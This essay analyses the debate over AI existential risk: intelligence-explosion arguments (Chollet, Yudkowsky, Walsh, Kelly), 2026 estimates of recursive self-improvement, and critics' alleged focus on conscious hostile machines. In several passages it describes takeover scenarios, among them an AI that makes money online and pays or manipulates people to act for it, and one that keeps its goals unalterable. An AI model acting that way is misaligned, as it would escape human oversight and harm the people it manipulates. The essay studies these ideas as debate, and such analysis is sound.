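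Chollet then considered an AI that researches AI. Each discovery makes it work faster, but is worth a constant fraction of the one before. Suppose the first discovery is worth 100 points and each later one half as much as the last. The AI's total knowledge will never exceed 200 points, which limits how much faster it can become. Because its discoveries also keep getting smaller, its rate of progress falls towards zero. Exponentially growing computing power could keep progress linear, and Chollet accepted that progress might look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

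Chollet acknowledged that this result depends on the supply of discoveries being finite. He accepted that a new paradigm adds to the supply, but argued that paradigms become harder to find in the same way. The simulation only partly supports the second step, because its first three figures fall by 61% and then 21%, not by a constant factor. Chollet told readers to treat the model as something they had read on "a random blog".

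In his 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply for MIRI, Chollet argued from bottlenecks instead. He thought improving a brain without improving its body, environment and tools would do little, like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while the rest of the line stays the same. He argued that most human intelligence is outside our heads, in books, computers and institutions. Civilization has long used these to build better tools, and he thought this self-improving loop had produced only linear progress. He added that military empires and personal investments are also self-improving systems that don't explode.

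In a later interview on the AI Podcast, he compared the process to a device that accelerates in proportion to its own acceleration. Air resistance would stop it from reaching infinite speed, and if someone removed the air, another limit would take over. He called this "exponential friction", and said it was an intuition he was not trying to prove.

### Replies from Yudkowsky and Barak

Yudkowsky recognised the target, since Chollet's "seed AI" was roughly his own idea from 1998. He was less happy that Chollet illustrated it with the film *Transcendence*, and wrote that a factual question calls for the best arguments on each side, not the most popular ones. He was relieved that the rest of the essay did not attack Kurzweil.

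Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows by a constant multiple at each step. Yudkowsky answered that world GDP plainly refutes this. It does refute the universal claim, because the world economy has grown roughly exponentially despite its bottlenecks. He attributed this growth to intelligent agents deliberately looking for ways around them. But GDP corresponds to a k of about 1 with a small constant, and its growth also reflects larger populations and more machinery. The example shows that bottlenecks need not make growth linear, but not that growth will be fast.

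Science is a closer comparison to an AI doing research. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress looks linear, but he blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and did not expect a single unified agent to have this problem. He also pointed out that every new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas knowledge in software can be copied.

One of the most important disagreements in the exchange is over why science slows. If discoveries get harder to make, an AI will slow down too, but it may not if the cause is that people are bad at organising themselves and take decades to train. Chollet cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as support. By his account, experts' ratings of the significance of major discoveries stayed roughly flat over time in physics, biology and medicine, which fits both explanations.

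Yudkowsky's other main reply was a comparison with chimpanzees. Chollet argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people tell us little about what a very different mind could do. By Chollet's reasoning, the fact that the smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets would show that no human can walk on the Moon. This is a strong reply to the claim that context prevents large differences in ability. But the human advantage over chimpanzees took millions of years to evolve, and much of it depends on accumulated culture, as Chollet said. The comparison therefore supports the possibility of superintelligence more than a fast takeoff.

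AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had just surpassed the best human players, is better evidence about speed. It learned by playing against itself for three days, without the database of human games that an earlier version had used. Yudkowsky argued that if one program can surpass everything people have learned about Go, a more general one might surpass what they know about reasoning or scientific research.

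However, Go is unusually convenient because a program can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won, which is rarely possible in research. AlphaGo Zero learned rapidly, but it did not design its own successor, so it is not an example of the loop that Chollet was attacking. Yudkowsky also described the rapid gains in Go as having happened without anything resembling a seed AI.

Yudkowsky and Chollet also used "self-improving" differently. Yudkowsky accepted that the world is full of self-improving systems if the phrase covers every process with a positive feedback loop, but thought the speed of a loop mattered more than its existence. His example was a nuclear weapon, whose feedback loop in neutrons is fast enough to be dangerous. The term is still ambiguous. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover cases where people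 do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out, so in that sense Chollet also believed in it.

Boaz Barak took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone does not explain why some people changed history. But he thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. Computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He also thought simulating a large population of ordinary people at high speed would speed up discovery. However, he expected the acceleration to come from people using better tools, and saw no benefit in treating computer systems as a new species.

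In the simple model's terms, Yudkowsky claimed a k of about 1 for the world economy and either a higher k or a much larger constant for AI. Barak's claim that science is accelerating implies only that k is above 0 for society as a whole. Chollet's argument implies a k below 0 if resources are fixed, because the linear progress he describes requires ever more resources, which the model's equation leaves out.

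### Walsh's six arguments and Kelly's "thinkism"

Walsh left the value of k more open, arguing only that growth would be slower than exponential or would run into a limit. In two of his six arguments, he questions whether reaching human level would start a runaway. One is that speed isn't enough, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The other is that people have no good reason to assume their own level of intelligence is a tipping point, since Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than they thought.

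Two more of Walsh's arguments concern the self-improvement loop. He distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. He also expected diminishing returns. If each generation of a system gains half as much as the one before, the system could improve forever without ever doubling its original intelligence.

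The last two arguments concern limits. Physical laws or the complexity of intelligence may set a maximum, and some problems are so hard that even exponentially faster computers could not solve them. Walsh did not claim to know where the maximum was, and he saw no reason to place it either near human intelligence or far above it.

Kelly made a more direct claim about the evidence. He defined exponential growth as AI's power doubling at regular intervals, and found no sign of it. He thought only the inputs were growing exponentially. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms, so levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly called this almost the opposite of an explosion. In the model's terms, he was claiming that k is close to 0, or negative once we allow for the growing inputs.

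This is a fair objection to Kurzweil, but not to every proponent. In December 2014, two proponents wrote on the World Economic Forum's site that they did not think AI capabilities progress exponentially in general. Most versions of Good's argument also concern what happens after machines take over AI research, so slow progress before then is weak evidence against them.

Kelly's charge of "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence is holding progress back, applies to more of his opponents. He argued that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because scientists need new experiments and a cell's metabolism takes time. Physicists a thousand times smarter, he said, would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He granted that simulations help, but said they run faster than reality only by leaving something out.

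This is a good reason to doubt the part of Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario in which a machine goes from designing proteins to building molecular factories within days. It's a weaker reason to doubt that software could improve quickly, because most AI experiments run on computers and people can speed them up by adding more computers. Yudkowsky allowed for some delay here too. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. Kelly accepted that AI would significantly accelerate discovery but denied that it would be instant.

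### Etzioni's poll about dates

Etzioni's poll doesn't measure opinion about a fast, self-improving singularity. According to AI Impacts, the AAAI sent it to 193 fellows on his behalf in March 2016. Its only question quoted a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book and asked when "we" would achieve it.

Dafoe and Russell objected to what Etzioni concluded from the answers. He had described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted the two-thirds who chose "more than 25 years" as people who did not see a threat. Russell himself had chosen that answer. Bostrom presumably would have too, since he thought expert surveys put too little weight on late dates. He also wrote in his book that his argument did not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence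 was inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell also compared the poll with one that did ask about harm, Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. By their account, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. They also cited a historical example. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is coming, though they can be wrong in either direction.

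The proponents' complaint is therefore justified on dates. The two proponents who wrote on the World Economic Forum's site had said much the same before the poll. They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, and wanted work to start early because they thought the work would take several decades.

### What measurements in 2026 found

For years, neither side could measure the strength of the loop. In September 2026, nine researchers, most of them academic economists, published a first estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. It measures the efficiency of algorithms by how much computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1% improvement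 in this efficiency makes further improvements arrive more than 1% faster, which is the same condition as a k above 1.

Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so Chollet and Walsh were right that ordinary research runs into diminishing returns. AI research has an additional loop, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers, which must come to more than 1:

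- The return to research, meaning how quickly efficiency grows compared with research effort. They estimated that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
- How much capability responds to efficiency. They used a figure of 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI uses to track how capable models are.
- How much research productivity rises with each extra point on that index.

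The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. By this estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They also found that the figure had been rising, and they did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

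The 9% is a rough estimate, because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while the AI company Anthropic reported roughly four times for one of its models in 2026. Anthropic also said its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research spending goes to running AI systems. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

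Walsh's observation that deep learning had not improved itself was true in 2016 but is now out of date. By 2026, AI agents had beaten previous results on some optimization problems and were helping to write the software behind their successors.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks has held up better, and Cunningham and colleagues expressed it mathematically. If training a system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, because the other process still uses half of the original total. They expected AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which they thought would probably cause growth spurts.

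Fast progress alone can't show which side was right. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the self-improvement loop as a balance between how much each improvement helps the next and how quickly further improvements get harder. In this model, companies can progress rapidly by spending more even if the loop is weak, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first look like ordinary growth. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is. Chollet could therefore be right that the loop runs through civilization as a whole and still be wrong that this keeps it slow. Burtsev illustrates these possibilities with scenarios but does not measure which one we are in.

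### Does a slow takeoff remove the danger?

None of the premises in the misaligned-optimizer argument is about speed. Dafoe and Russell attributed the risk to using an optimization process "more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". That could happen after a month of progress or after a century.

Speed still greatly affects how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, in the simple model, that a system starts to need close supervision when I reaches 5 and becomes dangerous when I reaches 10. With a k of 2, people have one unit of time between these two points. With a k of 0, they have 50. In the slower case, people have much more time to notice a badly specified goal, and other developers would probably have systems of similar ability that could help contain a dangerous one. A successful argument against the explosion therefore weakens the case for expecting catastrophe, especially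 the scenario where a single system gets far ahead before anyone can react. It doesn't show that a slowly improving system would have safe goals.

The critics' conclusions were consistent with their target being a fast, self-improving singularity. Walsh still expected superhuman AI, but argued that without runaway self-improvement its effects might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predicted. Kelly called superhuman AI a possible but remote threat, but agreed that engineers should work on giving AI values that match ours. Barak agreed with "the alarmists" that people should worry about deploying technology whose behaviour they can't fully predict.

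A limit on intelligence would damage the argument more than slow growth would, because if machines could never become much more capable than people, the first premise would fail however long people waited. Kelly asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, but he offered no evidence that they are, and AlphaGo Zero shows that they weren't in Go. Chollet did not rely on such a limit. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that civilization may eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than any single person's, though he expected this to take centuries. Someone who accepts everything in his essay still has to ask what those brains would be trying to do.

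## Were they attacking hostile robots and conscious machines?

Proponents complained that critics kept refuting the film story in which a machine becomes conscious and turns against people, instead of the misaligned-optimizer argument. The complaint fits two 2014 texts well, one by the philosopher John Searle and one by Brooks. It fits the six texts from 2016 and 2017 much less well, although Cegłowski's wording gives it some support.

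### The complaint

In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, his 2014 reply to Lanier and the others on Edge, Russell wrote that his main worry was how good machines could become at making decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". If people give such a machine the wrong goal, they end up like King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Neither the machine nor its builders need bad intentions for this to happen. Russell pointed out that better decision-making is the mainstream goal of AI research, which receives billions in funding every year.

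Tegmark's organisation set the complaint out for a general audience in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, and he used much of the same text in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The institute's example is a headline about Stephen Hawking and the "rise of robots", of the sort that newspapers print with a picture of an armed metal monster. It thought such articles combined three mistakes:

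- Consciousness: a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car has no experiences.
- Evil: people don't generally hate ants, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, too bad for the ants.
- Robots: an AI with an internet connection could make money on financial markets, then pay or manipulate people into acting for it.

The institute also answered the claim that machines can't have goals. It argued that the simplest explanation of how a heat-seeking missile moves is that its goal is to hit the target, and that the missile threatens a pilot whether or not it has feelings.

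In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that when he tells a ride-share driver that he works on AI, half the time the driver says, "Oh, like Skynet!" Skynet is the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Yudkowsky thought critics were understandably annoyed by such popular versions of AI risk, but he compared them to Deepak Chopra's writing on quantum mechanics, which has no bearing on physics no matter how many people read it.

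Some proponents also accepted that the critics might not have invented the position they attacked. The psychologist Steven Pinker, another contributor to the Edge conversation, thought AI dystopias projected "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, since being smart is not the same as wanting something. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, welcomed this as agreement with the orthogonality thesis. He worried that a machine could seek power without enjoying it, because taking over the world would help with almost any goal. But he acknowledged that Pinker and the others may have been responding to arguments they had heard from someone else.

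A critic can also mention consciousness or evil without relying on either. One way to tell is to replace "conscious" with "good at planning" and see whether the objection still works.

### Searle's review of Bostrom

Searle's objection fails this test. He reviewed *Superintelligence*, together with a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. The review builds on his Chinese room thought experiment from 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible answers, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

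His argument against Bostrom goes roughly as follows:

1. Some things are real regardless of what anyone thinks, while others exist only relative to an observer. Human consciousness is real in the stronger sense.
2. Computation exists only relative to an observer. In the example given in COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, a computer can add 2 and 2 and output 4, but this means nothing until a person interprets it.
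3. A computer therefore has no beliefs, desires or motivations of its own.
4. A machine that maliciously set out to destroy us would need a real motive, and there are no real motives without consciousness.
5. Superintelligent computers therefore won't rise up and kill us by themselves, although a person could program robots to kill people.

Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarised Searle's view that computers are dangerous only because people can misuse them, as they can misuse fire and nuclear reactions.

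The problem is in the fourth step. Searle agreed that a computer needs only the right behaviour to fly a plane or win at chess, but he thought malice had to be real. Bostrom never mentions malice in his argument. According to MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), he described his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia" (subjective experiences). In a footnote, he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have true intentionality (thoughts that are really about something), but added that the question seemed irrelevant.

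The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, showed that the Chinese room argument doesn't rule out an uprising even if it is correct. Searle had admitted that a program might, in principle, duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would need internal structures that play the role desires play in a person, even if it felt nothing. Häggström called these structures "z-desires", borrowing the z (for "zombie") from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody. Since a person can form a desire to see Manchester United win the league, or a desire to wipe out humanity, the program can form the corresponding z-desires and will act on them as the person would.

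Häggström gave a chess example for readers who found brain duplicates too speculative. A chess program adjusts how it scores positions by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It might learn to give a high score to having both rooks on the c-file when the pawns are arranged a certain way. It will then tend to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to. In Searle's terms the program doesn't want to do this, but its opponent still has to respond to the rooks.

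This is a convincing reply to Searle, but it supports less than Häggström's comparison with a paperclip maximizer suggests. The chess program's new z-desire concerns only chess. Häggström established that a lack of consciousness wouldn't stop a machine from forming a z-desire to remove people, but whether it would form one depends on whether it can represent people and plan around them. The Utrecht researchers made the same objection to Omohundro's chess robot.

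In an October 2016 article in *Nature*, Jim Davies acknowledged that general AI might be impossible without consciousness. If so, a theory showing that computers can't be conscious would also show that they can't be generally intelligent, and the first premise of the misaligned-optimizer argument would fail. Nobody in the debate had such a theory, and Searle didn't argue this way because he accepted that unconscious machines might match human behaviour. Davies also thought a conscious AI might be safer than an unconscious one, because it might feel some of what it saw other beings feel.

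### Brooks in 2014 and in 2017

Brooks's earlier post, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), had the same weakness. He argued that AI won't be a threat for centuries because nobody knows how to build a machine that is "intentionally evil to us". He thought people had confused recent advances in one part of AI with the far larger job of building "sentient volitional intelligence". He wrote that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

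MIRI praised the post for dispelling myths about current AI, but thought that Brooks and Searle both had a Hollywood plot in mind, in which machines become more human as they become more intelligent, until they acquire pride, resentment or greed and rebel. In Bostrom's scenario, machines get better at planning and scientific reasoning because those abilities are useful and profitable. They also become more autonomous and harder for people to inspect, and eventually they treat people as resources or competition because their plans work better that way. They need not become more like people at any stage.

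MIRI was right that Brooks's argument doesn't work against Bostrom. But Brooks was responding to a series of newspaper articles and to remarks by famous people outside AI, many of which were about malevolent machines, and his argument was a reasonable answer to the version of AI risk in the newspapers.

By September 2017, Brooks himself was distinguishing misaligned values from hostile machines, listing them as separate entries among four predictions. He accepted that mild versions of misaligned values already exist, such as when someone who has just bought a plane ticket sees advertisements for the same trip on every website. He blamed badly designed evaluation functions for this, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues meant by an accident. He rejected the paperclip scenario because he thought a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing.

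He thought the prediction of hostile machines was even more wrong than the one about misaligned values, and described such machines as a popular Hollywood fantasy since the late 1960s, citing *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*. Someone could reasonably dispute his answer on misaligned values, but the complaint that he confused that prediction with *The Terminator* fits his 2014 post but not his 2017 essay.

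### Cegłowski's sentient paperclip maximizer

Cegłowski's talk, published on his website Idle Words, is a harder case because it does describe the machines as sentient. In the talk, the paperclip maximizer is a computer that runs a paperclip factory, "becomes sentient", improves itself to godlike powers and fills the universe with paperclips. Cegłowski also describes Bostrom as imagining a program that "has become sentient" and is biding its time. Neither scenario requires sentience, as Bostrom's own definition makes clear.

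Cegłowski was accurate, however, about the machine's motives. He said it exterminates humanity "not because it's evil, but because our blood contains iron". He did call such machines "evil by default", but by "evil" he meant harmful, since he compared them to a plant on an alien planet, which would probably be poisonous by default. He likened the AI to a genie that is neither stupid nor malicious but takes every wish too literally, a comparison Russell had also used.

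Cegłowski made up his own example, in which researchers build a robot to tell jokes and then go home for the weekend. The robot spends the time making itself funnier. On Monday it greets them with a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who communicates with it. When people beg it to stop, it explains that it doesn't care whether they live or die and only wants to be funny. Cegłowski called this a caricature of Bostrom's argument, but the robot has no malice, and the story would work equally well if the robot had no experiences.

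In MIRI's 22-point reply, Matthew Graves didn't object to the word "sentient". His example of the minor points Cegłowski had misstated was about self-improvement. Cegłowski had said that an AI will want to improve itself whatever its goals, whereas Bostrom claimed only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals.

The word still matters to an audience, because an unnecessary condition can only make a conclusion seem less likely. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a very capable planner with the wrong goal would do terrible harm, and a 20% chance that a machine could ever be sentient. If the listener thinks disaster requires both and treats them as independent, their estimate of its chance falls from 50% to 10%. Cegłowski never made this argument, but someone in his Zagreb audience could have left believing it.

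Cegłowski's argument draws on consciousness in the last part of the talk, where he compares our understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. The alchemists had good clues but lacked the concepts and instruments to make sense of them. He thought our most important clue about the mind is the experience of consciousness, which we understand so poorly that "we can't even frame scientific questions about it". MIRI answered that "the mystery of consciousness seems orthogonal to the mystery of problem-solving", meaning that we might solve one without the other. Graves wrote that consciousness might turn out to be the use of a problem-solving procedure on itself, but that people who don't know what makes us conscious might still build a machine that flexibly achieves its goals.

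Chess and Go programs support Graves on narrow problems, since they beat the best human players without their designers needing a theory of consciousness. But Cegłowski's comparison was broader, and also listed sleep, dreams, emotion, language, play and child development as things we don't understand that may be important to intelligence. His argument is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about minds, including predictions that they will be safe.

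Cegłowski ended by saying that the pressing ethical questions are about people exploiting one another, or carelessly introducing immoral behaviour into automated systems, not about machines "becoming self-aware and taking over the world". Someone who heard only this ending would think he was arguing against *The Terminator*, but most of his objections don't mention self-awareness.

He also wasn't attacking the idea of a robot army. One of his objections was that an AI would initially have no body. He asked how Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and thought that an AI on a server would similarly be limited to talking to people. MIRI replied that an internet connection is enough to trade stocks, rent computers and hire staff. The AI could pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. This seems right, although the AI would still depend on people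 to do what it paid them for.

### The other four critics

None of the other four relied on hostile or conscious machines. Walsh and Kelly argued about how intelligence grows and what it can do, and Etzioni asked researchers only about dates. Kelly had been less careful in 2014. According to Muehlhauser, he told Edge that people imagined an AI making itself unalterable as "a selfish move" and that he couldn't see how this would benefit the AI. Muehlhauser replied with Bostrom's point that keeping a goal unchanged helps achieve it, so an AI needn't be selfish to do this.

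Chollet cited the film *Transcendence* as an example of people treating intelligence as a superpower. He objected to how much the machine in the film can do, and his objection would have been the same if the machine had been kind.

### Where the film image came from

Davies thought journalists were mostly responsible for bringing consciousness into the debate. He wrote that Gates, Hawking and others never mention it in their warnings, and that in news articles about AI threats the journalist almost always introduces it. His explanation was that people associate complicated plans with conscious thought, so they can't imagine a machine taking over the world without being conscious. He gave no count of articles in this short opinion piece, but Hawking's warning to the BBC fits the claim, since it was about a machine redesigning itself.

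Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that CNET and the BBC had covered researchers' open letter about AI without quotes or clarifications from the people who had helped write it.

Proponents also contributed to this image of AI risk. In a June 2014 CNBC interview, Musk explained his concern by saying that there had been movies about this, like *Terminator*. That October he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. His worry was about control, since the person in such stories always thinks he can control the demon, but a demon is also malicious. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek opened their 2014 article *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* with the film *Transcendence* to warn readers against dismissing the subject as science fiction. Chollet used the same film as an example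 three years later. The Future of Life Institute's reading list recommends an e-book with a *Terminator* scenario "more plausible than the movie version".

Bostrom's book also has cinematic passages, such as one Cegłowski quoted in which tiny factories all over the planet release nerve gas or "target-seeking mosquito-like missiles". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) went further, arguing that science fiction helped motivate the revival of superintelligence in Bostrom's book and mentioning HAL 9000, the malign computer in *2001*. Influence also ran the other way, since I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on that film, but neither direction of influence settles whether the idea is true.

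Seth Baum, director of a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote two papers in 2018 about the dispute itself. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, he judged that most scepticism so far had been honest intellectual debate, but he worried that in future companies could promote doubt about AI risk to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had done with smoking. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, he surveyed ways to prevent the spread of false claims and to correct them, and he stressed prevention because misinformation is hard to correct.

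It is fair to call the claim that Bostrom's argument needs a conscious or hateful machine misinformation, since anyone can check it against his book. Most of what Walsh, Kelly and Chollet wrote doesn't fit that description, because they were disputing how capable machines could become and how quickly, which were unsettled questions.

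## Does the argument need intelligence to lie on a single scale?

The misaligned-optimizer argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. It requires a machine that is much better than people at planning and acting, and such a machine could exist even if nobody had a sensible way to rank minds overall. But some well-known presentations of AI risk did place every mind on one line, and a few used the line to argue that AI would pass through the human range quickly. Kelly's essay is a much better answer to those presentations than to the misaligned-optimizer argument.

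### Kelly's ladder

Kelly's first heresy is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. According to Kelly, most technical people picture intelligence like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end, and a superintelligence off the chart. He named Bostrom's book as his example.

He compared this picture to the old ladder of being, which placed animals on rungs below people. Every species alive today comes from three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so cockroaches and bacteria are as highly evolved as we are. He thought the ladder of intelligence was equally unscientific, and challenged readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale, by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other mental abilities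 are weaker than ours.

Kelly's second heresy is that people don't have general-purpose minds, and that AIs won't either. He thought human intelligence was a very specific kind, which evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He also cited an engineer's maxim that nobody can optimize every dimension at once. A Swiss-army knife, for example, does many jobs tolerably and none of them very well. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly expected AIs, similarly, to exceed us in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do ...".

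Kelly's last claim is the part that matters for AI risk, and it is a forecast that could turn out to be right or wrong. It also conflicts with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because a machine that did everything better than we do would clearly be smarter than humans.

### What Bostrom wrote

Kelly was right that Bostrom's book contains drawings that put intelligence on a single scale. One chart plots a system's capability over time as it rises past the human baseline and then the combined ability of all humanity. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), Bostrom wrote that the best AI of the time was far below that baseline on "any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Another drawing puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side.

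That drawing follows Yudkowsky, who had argued that a chimp couldn't tell the two apart. In an essay on Read the Sequences, an online collection of his writing, he recalled showing his version to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at a conference in 2006. Hofstadter thought Einstein should be much further to the right. They disagreed about the spacing, but both spoke as though intelligence lay on a line. One reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky discussed the scale, objected to "the idea of intelligence as a scalar value", meaning a single number. So proponents knew of this objection long before Kelly made it.

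The spacing matters because proponents used it to argue about how fast AI would advance. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrated the reasoning with hypothetical dates. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030. If the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimp, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. The blog's author had at first found this very convincing but was now questioning it.

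The argument needs intelligence to lie on a single scale, and it also needs distances on that scale to correspond to how much work AI developers have to do. Nobody had shown that they do. Chess is evidence against this correspondence, because programs took decades to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of the world champion. Kelly's objection is strongest here, since nobody can use a scale without agreed units to estimate how long progress along it will take.

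Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale, however, because it compares a system with people domain by domain and requires it to be far ahead in "virtually all domains of interest". His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), also went field by field, and mentioned scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He also made Kelly's point about animals and calculators, writing that bats interpret sonar better than we do and that chess programs beat us at chess.

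He also described three forms of superintelligence, which differ in what they are good at:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and suits tasks that people can split into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they take.

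*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the difference with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person whose mind ran ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought some problems had so many interdependent parts that a loose collective could never solve them piecemeal. He suggested that philosophy might be one such problem, and compared our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs".

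Bostrom then partly reversed this by arguing that each form of superintelligence could eventually use its abilities to create the others, so all three would have the same "indirect reach" despite being directly good at different things. This nearly restores the single scale, because one threshold then matters more than the differences between minds. But it depends on a mind that is good enough at some things being able to build whatever it lacks, which is part of what the intelligence explosion argument was supposed to prove.

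In a passage that Rufus Pollock copied into his notes on the book, Bostrom warned readers against rolling every good quality into "one giant amorphous concept of mental functioning". The warning resembles Kelly's argument, but Bostrom was separating intelligence from wisdom and goodness, not dividing intelligence itself into parts.

### Felten's centre fielder

Felten thought superintelligence could exist even if Kelly was right on all five points. He had no settled view on whether human intelligence has one dimension or many, and he thought the question was open for machine intelligence. But he denied that having many dimensions makes it meaningless to compare intelligence.

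Felten compared intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting with power. These are separate skills, but every major league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of them, and therefore vastly better at the job.

We can make this exact by giving each mind a list of scores, called a profile, instead of a single score. One mind dominates another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. The abilities and numbers below are invented.

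| | Planning | Programming | Understanding people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Machine A | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Machine B | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Machine A dominates the human, so it comes out ahead however we weight the columns, as long as no weight is negative. We can therefore call it smarter without a single scale. Whether Machine B beats the human depends on the weights. It wins 20 to 18 if the columns count equally, but the human wins 24 to 23 if understanding people counts double. Neither result is more correct until someone gives a reason for the weights.

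Domination also gets harder as the list of abilities grows. If two minds have unrelated abilities and each comparison is like a coin flip, the chance that one particular mind beats the other at everything is 1 in 8 with three abilities and about 1 in a million with twenty. Domination is much more common if abilities tend to rise and fall together. Felten's example works so well partly because professional players are better than he is at everything to do with baseball, whereas two professionals would be harder to compare.

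A commenter on Felten's post thought the analogy begged the question, since we know which skills make a good centre fielder and can measure them objectively, but understand intelligence less well. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that a machine dominates us in all of intelligence. But baseball also suggests how to compare two players when neither dominates. A team cares about winning games, so it has reason to value some skills more than others.

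The misaligned-optimizer argument similarly depends on whether a machine could achieve its goals when people try to stop it. Kaura took this approach in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly. Kaura wasn't reassured that we might have to talk about "thinking styles" instead of higher intelligence, because some sets of skills would still let a machine shape the world more effectively than people can. Kaura therefore counted only performance on problems that matter for predicting and influencing the world, but admitted that we don't know very well which problems those are.

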